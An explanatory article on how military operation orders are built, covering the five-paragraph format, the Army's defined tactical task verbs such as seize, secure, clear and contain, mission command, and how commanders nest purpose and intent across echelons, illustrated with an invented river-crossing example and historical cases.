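# Tactical task verbs and commander's intent in military orders

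## How a military order is built

An operation order is a written or spoken directive in which a commander tells subordinate units what to do in a coming operation. NATO armies build it from the same five paragraphs. The verb in its central sentence has a meaning that the army has defined in print, so ordering a company to "seize" a bridge is different from ordering it to "secure" one. The reason for the task follows the verb, usually after the words "in order to". Commanders also add a short statement of intent, which gives the purpose of the whole operation and its end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. Subordinates use this statement to decide what to do when the plan fails.

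### Who writes orders for whom

Armies nest small units inside larger ones, and each level of command is called an echelon. In the U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024), a rifle squad has nine soldiers: a squad leader and two fire teams of four. Three rifle squads and a weapons squad, which carries the machine guns and anti-tank missiles, make a platoon of about forty under a lieutenant. Three rifle platoons with a mortar section and a drone team make a company. The next echelons up are the battalion, brigade and division, and a division can have well over ten thousand soldiers.

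Orders pass down the chain of command one level at a time. Under the American *Staff Officers Field Manual: The Staff and Combat Orders* (1940), the commander of the higher unit issued every order to the commander of the unit below, and each commander alone answered to his superior for all that his unit did or failed to do. A division commander therefore writes orders for brigades, not for companies. At battalion and above, staff officers do much of the drafting. A platoon leader has no staff, so he or she relies on the battalion's intelligence section for terrain studies and estimates of the enemy, then writes the platoon's order with help from the platoon sergeant and the radio operator.

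The U.S. Army expects every leader to understand the mission and intent one and two levels up, and even a rifleman should know the squad's and platoon's missions. Leaders below company level usually repeat the intent of the two commanders above them instead of writing their own.

A leader who learns of a new mission first sends out a warning order, a preliminary notice with whatever information is available, so that subordinates can start planning while the full order is still being drafted. If each echelon waited for a finished order from above, the squads would get theirs minutes before setting off. As a rule of thumb, the leader uses a third of the available time and leaves two thirds to subordinates. A company commander with nine hours would use three, the platoon leaders would use two of the remaining six, and the squad leaders would have four.

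### The five paragraphs

The common format is based on STANAG 2014, a NATO standardization agreement. In its ninth edition, *Formats for Orders and Designation of Timings, Locations and Boundaries* (2000), the participating nations agreed to use one set of paragraph headings for every operation order, whether for one service or several. The format covers orders of very different lengths. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Introduction to the Operations Order*, a handout for officer candidates, they range from a few instructions that a squad leader shouts in a fight to a division's order the size of a phone book. The handout's running example is a squad attack, which is small enough to follow from start to finish.

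Paragraph 1, Situation, covers the enemy and then friendly forces. In the Marine example, the candidates learn that their platoon is clearing an area to prevent attacks on nearby supply routes, that other squads are working to the east and west, and that no friendly troops are directly to the north. This paragraph also includes the higher commander's mission and intent, so subordinates hear that commander's reasons before their own task.

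Paragraph 2, Mission, is a single statement of the unit's task and its purpose. NATO does not allow sub-paragraphs in it. A commander can omit much of what subordinates already know, but must always write out the mission. It is the only paragraph where a drafter may never put "No Change", "See Annex" or "NIL".

Paragraph 3, Execution, sets out the plan, starting with the commander's intent. The concept of operations comes next and includes the scheme of maneuver, which explains how the parts of the unit will work together from start to finish. The Marines brief the scheme without naming anyone at first, which keeps every listener's attention on the whole plan. The tasks to subordinate units follow. In the squad attack, the third fire team is to suppress the objective, which means keeping the enemy there from fighting effectively for a time, so that the other two teams can clear it. The first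 team clears the right half and the second the left. The paragraph ends with coordinating instructions, which apply to two or more units and cover such things as the time of attack (0650 in one of the handout's examples), the order of movement and the route.

The task that a higher commander lists for a unit in paragraph 3 becomes the mission in paragraph 2 of that unit's own order. NATO therefore limits an operation order to the detail that subordinate commanders need to issue their own orders and to coordinate. A battalion commander who wrote out each platoon's route would be doing the company commanders' work, probably with a worse view of the ground.

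Paragraph 4 covers supply, casualties and prisoners. The U.S. Marine Corps calls it Administration and Logistics and teaches its contents as "beans, bullets, band-aids, and bad guys"; the U.S. Army calls it Sustainment. Paragraph 5, Command and Signal, covers radios and hand signals, where the leaders will be, and who takes over if the leader becomes a casualty. In the squad example, command passes to the leader of the first fire team, then the second, then the third.

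After the leader issues the order, the subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief. At a minimum, each states the unit's mission and intent, the next higher commander's intent, their own task and purpose, and the time at which they will issue their own order. This can expose a misreading before anyone has moved. Later changes go out as fragmentary orders, which abbreviate the format and modify the order already in force. According to *Combat Orders*, an older appendix for battalion task forces, warning orders and fragmentary orders are the normal means of communicating in combat. Subordinates must therefore already understand the full order, because much of what they hear during a fight amends it.

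### Taking a mission statement apart

A mission statement answers five questions. The U.S. Army's platoon manual has a one-sentence example for a platoon in the defense, which divides like this:

| Question | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "1st Platoon/B Company/1-31 Infantry" | One platoon, with its company and battalion |
| What | "defends" | The task, in this case a type of operation |
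| When | "no later than 281700(Z) December 2022" | By 5 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time on 28 December |
| Where | "from GL 375652 to GL 394660" | Between two map references about two kilometres apart |
| Why | "to prevent the envelopment of A Company, the battalion main effort" | To stop the enemy getting round the side of a neighbouring company on which the battalion's plan chiefly depends |

Many mission statements use a narrower verb than "defends", such as seize, block or suppress. The why concerns a different unit, A Company, because an enemy who got past First Platoon's two kilometres could attack that company from the flank or rear. If the enemy goes around both map references, a platoon that stays on its line would still be defending it, but the enemy would envelop A Company.

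The platoon leader takes the time and place from the company order and the purpose from the company's concept of operations. The task can take more work to find, because specified tasks (the manual's example is "Seize Objective Fox") are scattered through the higher order's paragraphs, annexes and map overlays, and the leader has to infer others. If the latest intelligence shows obstacles all round Objective Fox, the platoon will have to breach them, though nobody has written that down. The leader then identifies the essential task, the one that accomplishes the assigned purpose, and puts it in the mission statement. This task is usually already assigned in the company order, but the purpose still determines which task is essential, so the leader needs to know the purpose during planning, well before anything goes wrong.

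### Doctrine

The formats and definitions above belong to doctrine, an army's published guidance on how to conduct operations. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines doctrine as fundamental principles and the supporting tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols. Under this definition, doctrine "is authoritative but requires judgment in application".

Army regulations are published separately from doctrine and cover the Army's administration. Some Army policies carry penalties for anyone who fails to follow the procedure. Whatever a manual recommends, commanders' decisions must comply with U.S. and international law and, in some cases, the law of the host nation. Doctrine is less binding. The U.S. Army calls the techniques in its platoon manual "descriptive, not prescriptive", and an officer who departs from one for a good reason is using the judgment that the manual calls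 for.

Definitions do not quite fit this account. A company commander can decide whether a platoon should seize a hill or go around it, and the platoon leader can decide how to get there. But if either of them also decided what "seize" means, the definition would be of little use to the other. A definition is valuable because it lets people leave things unsaid. The U.S. Army gives the example of a change of main effort. Soldiers who know the term know that most priorities, including fire support and supply, change with it, so the commander does not have to specify every detail.

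Definitions can change between editions, so a manual's date matters. The Army's task verbs come from the U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023), which replaced two manuals from 2013. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which gave staffs the rules for writing orders, took over several chapters of an older staff manual. The platoon manual with the mission statement above dates from January 2024, though Battle Order's *21st Century US Army Force Structure Reference Data & Manuals*, a reference list, dates the same title June 2025. In the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026), the officials in charge of doctrine describe rapid updates based on soldiers' experience with drones, replacing a process that took years.

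### Mission command

In mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them most of the choice of how. They do this because a commander away from the fighting cannot see what the subordinate sees, and the courier or radio may fail just when the plan does. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to Prussian officers who reformed their army after Napoleon beat it at Jena. They realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better to threats and brief openings if they had the authority to decide. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik*, into its drill regulations in 1888.

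American regulations took up parts of the same idea. The Army's 1905 field regulations warned against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive or its writer could not foresee the circumstances. Such an order should stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". By 1940, the *Staff Officers Field Manual: The Staff and Combat Orders* also required subordinates to report when a change in the situation prevented them from complying with an order. If they could not report, they were to act on their own judgment and the commander's policy, then report what they had done as soon as they could.

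The U.S. Army has struggled to practise mission command in garrison, partly because of bureaucratic processes there, according to an analysis of 52 student research projects in War Room (2025), the online journal of the U.S. Army War College. The term also caused confusion for some years because earlier Army doctrine used it for a philosophy, a system and a category of military tasks, so leaders had different expectations of it. The 2019 edition narrowed the term to the approach alone and brought back "command and control" for the rest.

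A commander who lets subordinates decide how to carry out a task relies heavily on telling them what to do and why. The task verb has a fixed meaning, which is supposed to let the officer who writes it and the soldier who reads it picture the same action, and agree on what would count as having done it, without a page of explanation. The reason appears in the mission statement and again in the commander's intent, and is supposed to guide the choices that the verb leaves open. It should also help a subordinate work out what still needs doing when the task no longer makes sense.

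## Choosing the task verb

Commanders can choose a task verb from Appendix B of the U.S. Army manual *FM 3-90, Tactics* (2023), which defines 27 tactical mission tasks and gives map symbols for most of them. The table below shortens the definitions, and its last column lists what the commander adds when assigning each task. Direct fire comes from weapons such as rifles and tank guns, whose users aim at a target they can see. Indirect fire comes from mortars and artillery, which can shoot over a hill.

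| Task | Meaning | What the commander adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by fire | Engage an enemy from a distance, without closing in | The effect wanted on the enemy |
| Block | Deny the enemy an area or an approach | Usually a time or event that ends the task |
| Breach | Break through an enemy obstacle or open a passage in it | |
| Bypass | Deliberately avoid an obstacle or enemy force | |
| Canalize | Restrict enemy movement to a narrow zone | |
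| Clear | Eliminate all enemy forces in an area | If wanted, a minimum size of enemy force |
| Contain | Stop, hold or surround an enemy force | If wanted, an enemy unit, an area or a period |
| Control | Maintain physical influence over an area | |
| Counterreconnaissance | Counter enemy scouting and surveillance | |
| Destroy | Leave an enemy force unable to fight until someone rebuilds it | |
| Disengage | Break contact with the enemy | |
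| Disrupt | Upset the enemy's formation or tempo, so that it attacks too early or piecemeal | |
| Exfiltrate | Get soldiers out of enemy-held areas by stealth or deception | |
| Fix | Stop the enemy moving from a specific location | The period |
| Follow and assume | Follow and support a lead force, and take over its mission if it cannot continue | |
| Follow and support | Follow and support a lead force | |
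| Interdict | Prevent, disrupt or delay the enemy's use of an area or route | The duration and the exact effect |
| Isolate | Seal an enemy off from support and deny it freedom of movement | |
| Neutralize | Make the enemy incapable of interfering with an operation | The target and the duration |
| Occupy | Move into an area and control it, without opposition | |
| Reduce | Destroy an encircled or bypassed enemy force | |
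| Retain | Prevent the enemy from occupying or using terrain | The area and the duration |
| Secure | Prevent the enemy from damaging or destroying a force, facility or place | The duration |
| Seize | Take possession of an area by overwhelming force | |
| Support by fire | Engage the enemy with direct fire to help another unit maneuver | The enemy force, the timing, the general firing location, the unit to support and the effect |
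| Suppress | Temporarily degrade a force or weapon | |
| Turn | Force the enemy from one approach onto another | |

Some of these verbs, such as breach and occupy, describe what the friendly unit does, and others, such as fix and turn, describe what happens to the enemy. The U.S. Army's earlier manual *FM 3-90-1* (2013) listed the two kinds in separate columns, with seize, secure and clear among the friendly actions and contain among the effects on the enemy. Drafters still need the distinction because the Army warns that a friendly action rarely makes a clear mission by itself, and wants a solid purpose added.

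### Seize, secure, clear and contain

A unit that seizes an objective "takes possession of a designated area by using overwhelming force". It has to attack, and it expects opposition. If nobody resists, the Army calls the task "occupy". Once the unit has the objective, the enemy can no longer place direct fire on it. As part of seizing the objective, the unit also clears the ground inside by killing, capturing or driving out all the enemy there.

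To secure a place, a unit must stop the enemy from damaging, destroying, overrunning or occupying it. The unit must also protect the place from direct fire and observed indirect fire, which is shelling that someone watches and corrects. The Army summarizes this as making the place safe enough to build and project combat power, a unit's total means of fighting. The unit does not have to occupy the surrounding ground if it can otherwise keep the enemy from entering or firing on the place. The commander states how long the task lasts, either by giving a length of time or by naming an event that ends it.

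A unit that clears an area "eliminates all enemy forces" within it. It destroys them, captures them or makes them withdraw, so that they can no longer put up organized resistance and interfere with the unit's mission. Finding them takes thorough reconnaissance. The commander can limit the task to enemy forces above a stated size, and then part of the unit watches the smaller groups while the rest goes around them. "Clear" also means to completely remove an obstacle, which engineers usually do after the fighting has moved on.

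A unit that contains an enemy force "stops, holds, or surrounds" it. The enemy has to concentrate on one front and cannot withdraw any of its force for use elsewhere, although it can still move within the area. The commander can set the limits of the task by naming an enemy unit, an area or a period.

In an invented example, an enemy platoon of thirty soldiers holds a village of forty houses on the east bank of a river. Most of them are in the houses nearest the bridge. An enemy observer sits on a ridge two kilometres further east, with a radio and a clear view of the bridge, and can call for mortar fire. An American infantry company with three rifle platoons is on the west bank. Its commander could receive any of these four tasks:

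| Task | What must be true | Must the company stand on the ground? | What it may leave undone | Force needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the bridge | The company holds the objective, no enemy remains inside it, and none can hit it with direct fire | Yes | Enemy soldiers in houses with no shot at the bridge; mortar fire from further away | Overwhelming force, in an attack across a river |
| Secure the bridge | For the stated time, the enemy cannot take it, damage it or hit it with direct or observed indirect fire | No, if it can protect the bridge from elsewhere | Enemy soldiers who can neither reach the bridge nor bring fire on it | Enough to deal with every position that threatens the bridge, including the ridge |
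| Clear the village | Every enemy soldier there is dead, captured or gone | It must go through the whole village, but need not stay | The observer, the soldiers who got away, any damage to the bridge | Enough to search forty houses and fight in some of them |
| Contain the enemy platoon | The platoon cannot leave or send soldiers elsewhere | No | Almost everything: the enemy still has the village and probably the bridge | Enough to cover the ways out for as long as the task lasts |

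Suppose enemy engineers blow up the bridge just as the first American squad gets across. The rest of the company follows in boats and drives the enemy out of the nearby houses. The company now possesses the area, and the enemy can't place direct fire on it, so by definition the company has seized its objective, even though no vehicle can cross. Only "secure" covers damage, so a commander who needs the bridge intact has to use that verb or state the requirement in the purpose.

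Secure also covers more kinds of fire. After the company has seized the bridge, the observer on the ridge could still direct mortar fire onto it. To secure the bridge, the company has to remove the observer or silence the mortars, which could take more soldiers than the assault did. The Marine Corps Association's *Terminology and Graphics*, written by Marine staff trainers, says however that securing an area potentially takes far less time and resources than seizing it, because only seizing includes clearing. The older Marine definition it uses does not mention incoming fire. Where the enemy has no mortars and no view of the place, securing probably takes less than seizing under the Army's wording too.

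The Army's definition of "secure" does not specify who holds the place at the start. In the village, the enemy holds the bridge, so the company would have to attack before it could protect the bridge. An order to "secure the bridge" implies that attack without stating it, and a company commander who thought the bridge was already in friendly hands might bring a guard force.

In *Talking the Talk*, a column on tactical vocabulary, Baillergeon and Sutherland (2007) joke about what the American services do when ordered to secure a building. The Navy turns off the lights and locks the door, the Army occupies it, the Marines assault it and then defend it, and the Air Force takes out a three-year lease with an option to buy. Under the 2023 definition, even the Army does more than the order requires, since a unit can secure a building without occupying it.

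### Why clearing takes more than containing

Commanders have to match the missions they assign to the resources they give their units. As the U.S. Army explains, an attacking unit needs more combat power to clear enemy forces from an area than to contain them there, and a defending unit needs far more to destroy an enemy force than to disrupt it.

A few machine-gun positions covering the road, the riverbank and the fields might contain the enemy platoon in the village, because its soldiers would have to cross open ground to break out. To clear the village, the company has to find thirty people in forty houses, and the defenders choose when to start shooting. The company also has to leave soldiers in the houses it has searched, or the enemy can move back in.

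But a containing force stays tied up for as long as the task lasts. The Army notes that an encircling force is itself fixed until someone reduces the enemy inside. Some encircled units are too demoralized at first to resist seriously, but most recover and try to break out if nobody attacks them. Containing a well-supplied encircled force takes a force of about the same size. In 1944, German troops held on in fortified French ports after the Allies had liberated the rest of the country, and isolating each German division there took roughly one Allied division. A force that lacks supplies is much easier to contain. In 1973, a single Israeli division isolated the Egyptian Third Army.

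A well-supplied enemy platoon could therefore tie down an American platoon for a week, while clearing the village might take the whole company an afternoon of hard fighting. The Army's comparison is sound for the strength a unit needs at any one time. Whether it holds for the total effort over a long operation depends on the enemy's supplies and on what else the containing troops could have been doing.

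Commanders made a similar choice when they asked Army engineers for obstacles such as minefields. *Definitions and Doctrine* (Orlov, 1993), an infantry major's study of the Army's vocabulary, reproduces the engineers' planning factors: 0.5 to disrupt an attacker, 1.0 to fix it, 1.2 to turn it and 2.4 to block it. Engineers applied the factor to their quantities of mines and other material, so a commander who asked them to block when disrupting would have been enough used almost five times as much.

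### What else a definition can contain

Several of the Army's definitions include a contrast with a similar verb. A blocked enemy can move in any direction except the obstructed one, while a fixed enemy cannot move in any direction. The sentence that defines block mentions only denying the enemy access, so without the contrast a reader might assume that a blocked enemy has to stay put. If the company has orders to block the road over the bridge and the enemy platoon marches away to the east, the company has still done its task. If its orders were to contain the platoon, it has failed. If its orders were to fix the platoon in the houses by the bridge, it fails as soon as the platoon moves to the far end of the village.

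Suppress and neutralize differ in how long the effect lasts. A suppressed machine gun works again once the fire on it lifts or shifts, while a neutralized one may need repairs or a new crew first. Control differs from secure because enemy fire can land in a controlled area, though enemy ground forces cannot move through it. A unit can control an area without occupying it, although occupying it requires control.

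Some task verbs also require the commander to specify the effect wanted. In an attack by fire, a unit engages the enemy from a distance when the mission does not require taking the objective, and the commander must state an effect such as neutralize, fix or disrupt. If the company commander only tells a weapons squad on the west bank to attack the houses by fire, the squad leader does not know whether to pin the enemy down until noon or put the enemy's machine guns out of action. The difference between effects can be large. According to the 1988 artillery manual that Orlov quotes, suppressing a target takes little ammunition but usually works only while the firing continues, and destroying one usually takes a great deal.

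Other verbs differ in how much freedom they give the unit. A battle position is a defensive location facing a likely enemy approach, and units do not normally hold one at all costs. A commander ordered to defend a battle position has the option of moving off it, but one ordered to retain it needs to know which specific conditions must exist before the unit can leave. To retain ground is to prevent the enemy from occupying or using it, and a unit with this task expects an attack and prepares for a fight that it may be unable to break off. Suppose a platoon leader in the captured village sees enemy tanks coming and finds a better position two hundred metres back. The leader can move the platoon there if the order is to defend the battle position, but must first check whether the conditions for leaving exist if the order is to retain it. "Defend" is not among the 27 tasks, so a drafter who read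 only that list would miss the comparison.

Some definitions also specify part of the method, although mission command normally leaves that to the subordinate. A unit exfiltrates by stealth, deception or other hidden means, and a unit attacking by fire does not close with the enemy. Other definitions limit where the verb can be used in a plan. Fixing is always a supporting effort, so if a commander assigns "fix" to the unit making the main attack, either the verb or the plan is wrong.

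### How fixed the meanings are

Commanders can use words for the task that are not on the U.S. Army's list of 27, and many words in mission statements have only their ordinary English meaning. The Army does require a shared understanding of the task within the unit. When commanders and staffs from company to corps instruct subordinates, they should use the Army's *Operational Terms* as their dictionary for the words it has defined. A reader cannot always tell whether a word has an Army definition. For example, "hold the bridge" looks just as technical as "retain the bridge", but only "retain" is on the list.

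Ordinary verbs are often good enough for a mission statement. In *The Application of Doctrinal Language to Mission Statements in Low Intensity Environments*, Lapinsky (2009), then a Marine captain, argued that mission statements should rest on doctrinal language without being limited to it. His examples were "train", for work with a host country's security forces, and "recover", for a downed drone, which few squad leaders would need defined.

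The American-led command in the 1991 Gulf War used a verb from outside doctrine for its main task, to "eject" Iraqi forces from Kuwait, because its planners thought no standard term met the requirement. Orlov replied that "clear", as defined in the 1992 infantry battalion manual, would have fitted perfectly, though that manual came out after the war. The dictionary of the time had only "clear enemy in zone", which suggested a smaller operation. Still, "eject" is plain English, and generals were unlikely to confuse it with another action.

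The verb "clear" has caused worse trouble. Baillergeon and Sutherland describe an exercise at the National Training Center, the Army's desert training ground in California. A brigade ordered its light infantry battalion to clear a mountain pass one kilometre long, which an enemy company was defending with tank ditches, minefields and wire. A second battalion, with tanks and armoured infantry carriers, was to drive through at dawn and attack the main enemy position about three kilometres beyond. The light battalion attacked at one in the morning. After repeated radio calls from the brigade commander, the light battalion's commander reported that the way was open, and the armoured battalion set off half an hour late. It found the lanes through the obstacles well marked, but came under heavy fire from the sides of the valley. By noon it had to pull back, and the division lost a day.

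According to Baillergeon and Sutherland, the light battalion's commander had understood the task as clearing the obstacles, and all the obstacles had lanes through them. The armoured battalion's commander had expected a pass without effective enemy resistance. The brigade commander had not told either of them which he meant. Under the 2023 definitions, the light battalion had breached the obstacles. It had not cleared them even in the engineering sense, which means removing obstacles completely, a task engineers do not do under fire. The Army's manual still gives both senses of clear, so two tired officers could probably misunderstand each other in the same way today.

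At least six other verbs on the list have a second meaning in the same manual: block, control, disrupt, fix, reduce and turn. The two meanings of fix nearly contradict each other. A company ordered to fix an attacker must stop it from moving at all, while engineers who build obstacles to fix an attacker are trying to slow it down inside an area. The surrounding words usually show which meaning is intended, but they did not in the mountain pass.

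Even when everyone has the same sense in mind, the definitions contain terms that need judgment, such as "overwhelming" force or a place that is "safe enough". The definition of clear refers to both all enemy forces and organized resistance. Suppose the company reports the village clear, and an hour later a lone soldier in a cellar shoots a truck driver. The report was wrong if "all" means every soldier, but defensible if the test is organized resistance. The commander can settle much of this by stating in the order the minimum size of enemy force that the company must clear.

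"Destroy" has a similar problem. An enemy force counts as destroyed when it is combat-ineffective, and how much damage that takes depends on the force's type, discipline and morale. A 1992 armoured forces manual set the threshold at 75 percent killed, but Orlov objected that it did not specify whether this meant 75 percent of the whole force or of critical items such as tanks. The Marine staff trainers add that someone has to measure the percentage, so the commander must set aside reconnaissance and analysts to find out whether the unit has finished its task.

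The definitions are still useful. In 1991, two American corps had orders to destroy Iraq's Republican Guard. By Orlov's account, it was not destroyed in the doctrinal sense, and Saddam Hussein later used it to crush Kurdish and Shi'ite resistance. The decision to end the campaign was largely political and had little to do with the verb. But because "destroy" had a definition, officers could later compare the result with the order, even without agreeing on an exact percentage. For most of the verbs, the definition establishes what kind of result the commander wants, but the order often still has to specify how much of that result is enough.

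### A procedure for choosing

A drafter can work through the choice in roughly the order below. In the village example, suppose the battalion needs to send its tanks over the bridge at dawn.

1. Decide whether the task is mainly about the enemy, a piece of ground or something to protect. Here it is the bridge, and the enemy platoon matters only because it could stop the tanks. Drafters can easily get this wrong out of habit. William Lind, a military reformer whom Orlov cites, complained that thousands of Marine orders used "seize and hold", which focused Marines on the ground at the expense of the enemy.
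2. Write down in plain words what must be true, and for how long. The bridge must be standing, and nobody may fire on it from the time the first tank crosses until the last one is over.
3. Find the verb whose definition covers this, then read the definitions of its neighbours. Secure fits. Control does not, because enemy fire could still land on the bridge.
4. Compare the verb with the situation at the start. The enemy holds the bridge, so the company must seize it and then secure it until the last tank has crossed. If the enemy blows it up first, the company cannot fully carry out the order, and it should be clear to everyone that this is so.
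5. Work out what the task will take. Three platoons probably cannot seize the bridge, clear all forty houses and deal with the observer on the ridge before dawn. One platoon could contain whatever enemy is left at the far end of the village, and the battalion's mortars could neutralize the observer. If that is still too much, the commander has to ask for more troops or choose a less demanding verb.
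6. Fill in the blanks. "Secure" needs an end, in this case the last tank. If a weapons squad is to support the assault by fire, its leader needs to know which enemy to shoot at, when, from roughly where, which platoon to support, and whether to fix the enemy or suppress it.
7. If no verb on the list fits, use a plain English one and define it in the order. The Marine Corps Association article suggests a sentence beginning "By deny I mean", or a glossary attached to the order.

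### Usual errors

The most common error is to use a defined word without knowing its definition. According to Orlov, a 1989 Army newsletter on lessons from training listed two recurring faults. Commanders and staffs did not know the correct definition, or used a variation they had picked up from experience. They also put non-standard terms into orders for mixed forces, where some of the units did not understand them. Orlov added a third cause, disagreement among the Army's own branches. Army aviators, for example, wrote that helicopters would "blunt" an attack but never defined the word.

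Sometimes a commander misunderstands a term that his subordinates understand correctly. A former commander of the National Training Center described in 1992 how this happens. During a battle, a commander thinks the artillery is not supporting his intent. At the review afterwards, he learns that the gunners achieved exactly what he had asked for and that he had misunderstood the doctrinal terms he used. The mistake can be hard to spot without a review because, to the commander, his subordinates appear disobedient or incompetent.

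Verbs can also change as orders pass down the chain of command. The Marine staff trainers often saw a higher headquarters order a division to "seize" something, and the division's own order change this to "secure". Under the Army's definitions, the change removes the explicit requirement to attack and adds one to protect against observed shelling. The division's subordinates may then plan for the wrong fight, even if they all know the definition of "secure".

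Slang does less harm if the staff translates it into precise terms in the written order. In ClearanceJobs, the former Army strategist Steve Leonard recalls a brigade commander who told his staff to "schwack" the enemy during an exercise. The leader of the observing team later lectured the audience on imprecise language. The brigade commander then had his operations officer read out the written order, in which the staff had used every term correctly.

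Another mistake is to name a method instead of a task. Lapinsky's typical example was "conduct a presence patrol in order to maintain stability in the area". Patrolling is a method, and the order doesn't state what task the squad should accomplish by patrolling. A regimental commander with a staff might welcome such a loose task because it leaves room to plan, but a squad leader can do little with it. Lapinsky suggested a task such as reconnoiter, interdict or screen, with separate tasks for talking to residents and gathering information. Without such a task, he warned, the Marines on patrol might see themselves more as targets than as fighters.

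Attack by fire and support by fire are easy to confuse because in both cases soldiers shoot at an enemy from a distance. Only a unit supporting by fire does so to help another unit move, so it must know where the advancing soldiers are and when to stop firing or shift its aim. If the company commander orders the weapons squad to "attack by fire" while a rifle platoon is crossing the bridge, the machine gunners cannot tell from the verb that they need to watch for that platoon.

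## Stating the purpose and the commander's intent

The U.S. Army wants a solid purpose attached to tasks that describe only friendly action, probably because a unit can complete such a task without knowing much about what it has achieved. For example, a company that has occupied a hill mostly knows its own location, while one that has fixed an enemy platoon knows its effect on the enemy.

The U.S. Army wants commanders to put particular emphasis on the purpose when they assign tasks to subordinate units. A useful "in order to" clause names a result beyond the task itself. In "Secure the bridge in order to control the crossing," the clause only restates the task, so a company commander doesn't learn why the bridge matters.

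### One task, two purposes

Suppose the company in the village example has orders to secure the bridge and has already taken it. Before dawn, mortar shells knock a hole in the roadway. People can still get across in single file, but the bridge will no longer carry a truck, let alone a tank. The radio is dead, so the company commander has to decide what to do from the order alone. The answer depends on what came after "in order to":

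| Question | "Secure the bridge in order to let refugees cross to the west bank" | "Secure the bridge in order to deny it to the enemy" |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the hole? | Serious. The sick, the old and anyone with a cart are stuck on the east bank | Useful. Enemy tanks can't cross either |
| What does the company need? | Engineers, planks, boats and stretchers | Mines and anti-tank missiles, in case the enemy starts repairs |
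| Where do the soldiers go? | Around the bridge, to manage the crowd, and towards the ridge, to stop the shelling | Along the bank, where they can shoot at anyone repairing the roadway or looking for a way round |
| What if a patrol finds a ford a kilometre upstream? | Send the refugees there and protect the ford too | Block the ford, because the enemy can find it as well |
| When is the task over? | When the last refugees are across | When the enemy can no longer use the bridge |

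The order to deny the bridge is odd because securing a bridge includes protecting it from enemy damage, yet here the damage is most of what keeps the enemy from using it. Perhaps the drafter chose the wrong verb and should have written "block the road". Or perhaps the battalion wants the bridge standing because it plans to attack across it next week, but left that out of the order. The company commander should therefore be slow to blow up the rest of the bridge, even though that would serve the stated purpose.

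A drafter who writes the purpose next to the verb has a chance to notice a mismatch between the two before the order goes out. Once the order is out, the company commander can resolve the mismatch only by knowing what the battalion, and possibly the brigade, is trying to do.

### Nesting

Commanders therefore link their purposes, so that each unit's purpose serves the task or the purpose of the unit above. General William DePuy, who ran the Army's doctrine in the mid-1970s, eventually called this "nesting", according to Patterson, in *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 history of the idea. In the version of the village example where the battalion's tanks have to cross at dawn, three levels of orders might look like this:

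| Unit | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Isolate the enemy garrison in a town ten kilometres east of the river | To prevent the garrison from reinforcing the defence of a port further north |
| Battalion | Seize the crossroads outside the town | To close the garrison's last supply road |
| Company | Secure the bridge | To let the battalion's tanks reach the crossroads |

The company secures the bridge so that the tanks can reach the crossroads, which the battalion has to seize. The battalion seizes the crossroads to cut the garrison's supply road, because the brigade's task is to isolate the garrison.

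If the bridge falls into the river, a company commander who also knows the purpose of the task will look for another place where tanks can cross, while one who knows only the task has nothing left to secure. Knowing the battalion's purpose helps the commander judge what else matters. If a patrol on the east bank finds enemy supply trucks using a farm track that avoids the crossroads, the tanks could reach their objective and achieve very little. The patrol's report could then matter more than the bridge, but only someone who knows about the supply road would see that.

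Soldiers who concentrate on the object named in the order can miss another way to achieve its purpose. *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 study by Ryan, an Army major, gives the example of Remagen, on the Rhine. By his account, leaders there were so intent on taking the heavily defended bridge they had been ordered to seize that they nearly ignored a second bridge that was free for the taking. The higher commander needed forces across the river, and either bridge would have served that purpose.

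Two letters from the American Civil War show nesting without any modern format. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he wanted all parts of the Union army to work together. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push into the interior and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant declined to set a plan of campaign and asked Sherman to send him one. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, showed that he understood what his campaign was supposed to do for the others. He promised to keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his force against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general.

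Units can also see from nested purposes who is supporting whom, as Ryan points out. In the example, the company's purpose concerns the tanks, so the company is supporting them. The tanks are the battalion's main effort because they will seize the crossroads and close the road, which is the battalion's purpose. If mortar ammunition runs short, everyone can work out who should get it.

A company commander's intent should nest within the higher commanders' intents without copying them. In *Commander's Intent*, a paper drawing on exercises at a combat training center, Army captain Dotterer describes company commanders who thought their intent had to mirror those of battalion and brigade. Their statements grew into long briefings on matters beyond a company's scope. He advises them to reread both higher intents, compare them with the company's stated and implied tasks, and work out the single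 most important thing the company must do. If a company has several conflicting missions, its commander should ask the battalion commander which one matters most. Dotterer concedes that this question may be hard to answer, but a battalion commander who can't answer it has probably not nested the company's missions under one purpose.

### What goes into an intent statement

The purpose in a mission statement explains one unit's task, while the commander's intent covers the whole operation. The U.S. Army uses the definition from joint doctrine, "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the military end state the commander wants. Under this definition, the statement should also support mission command, give the staff a focus, and help subordinate and supporting commanders get the right results without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned.

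Commanders choose the format of their intent, which may include the purpose, key tasks and end state. The purpose in the intent should be broader than the "why" of the mission statement, not repeat it. It relates the purpose of the unit's operation to the higher commander's intent and concept of operations, so Army writers often call it the expanded purpose. In the example, the battalion's mission statement already includes closing the supply road, so its intent should add that the brigade is isolating the garrison to keep it away from the port.

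Key tasks are the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state. They might concern terrain that the force must control or an effect it must have on the enemy. The commander does not assign them to specific units, although subordinates may infer their own tasks from them. The commander should state a purpose for each key task, because subordinates will rely on these tasks when the concept of operations no longer fits the situation.

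The end state describes the friendly force in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population when the operation is over.

In the Army's view, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Soldiers two echelons down, which for a battalion commander means the platoons, should easily remember it and clearly understand it without the order in front of them. The Army also wants commanders to write the statement personally and, when possible, to deliver it face to face, so that subordinates can ask what they mean. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma, recalled that the only part of each operation order he wrote himself during the Second World War was the intention, because every action in the army was supposed to follow from it.

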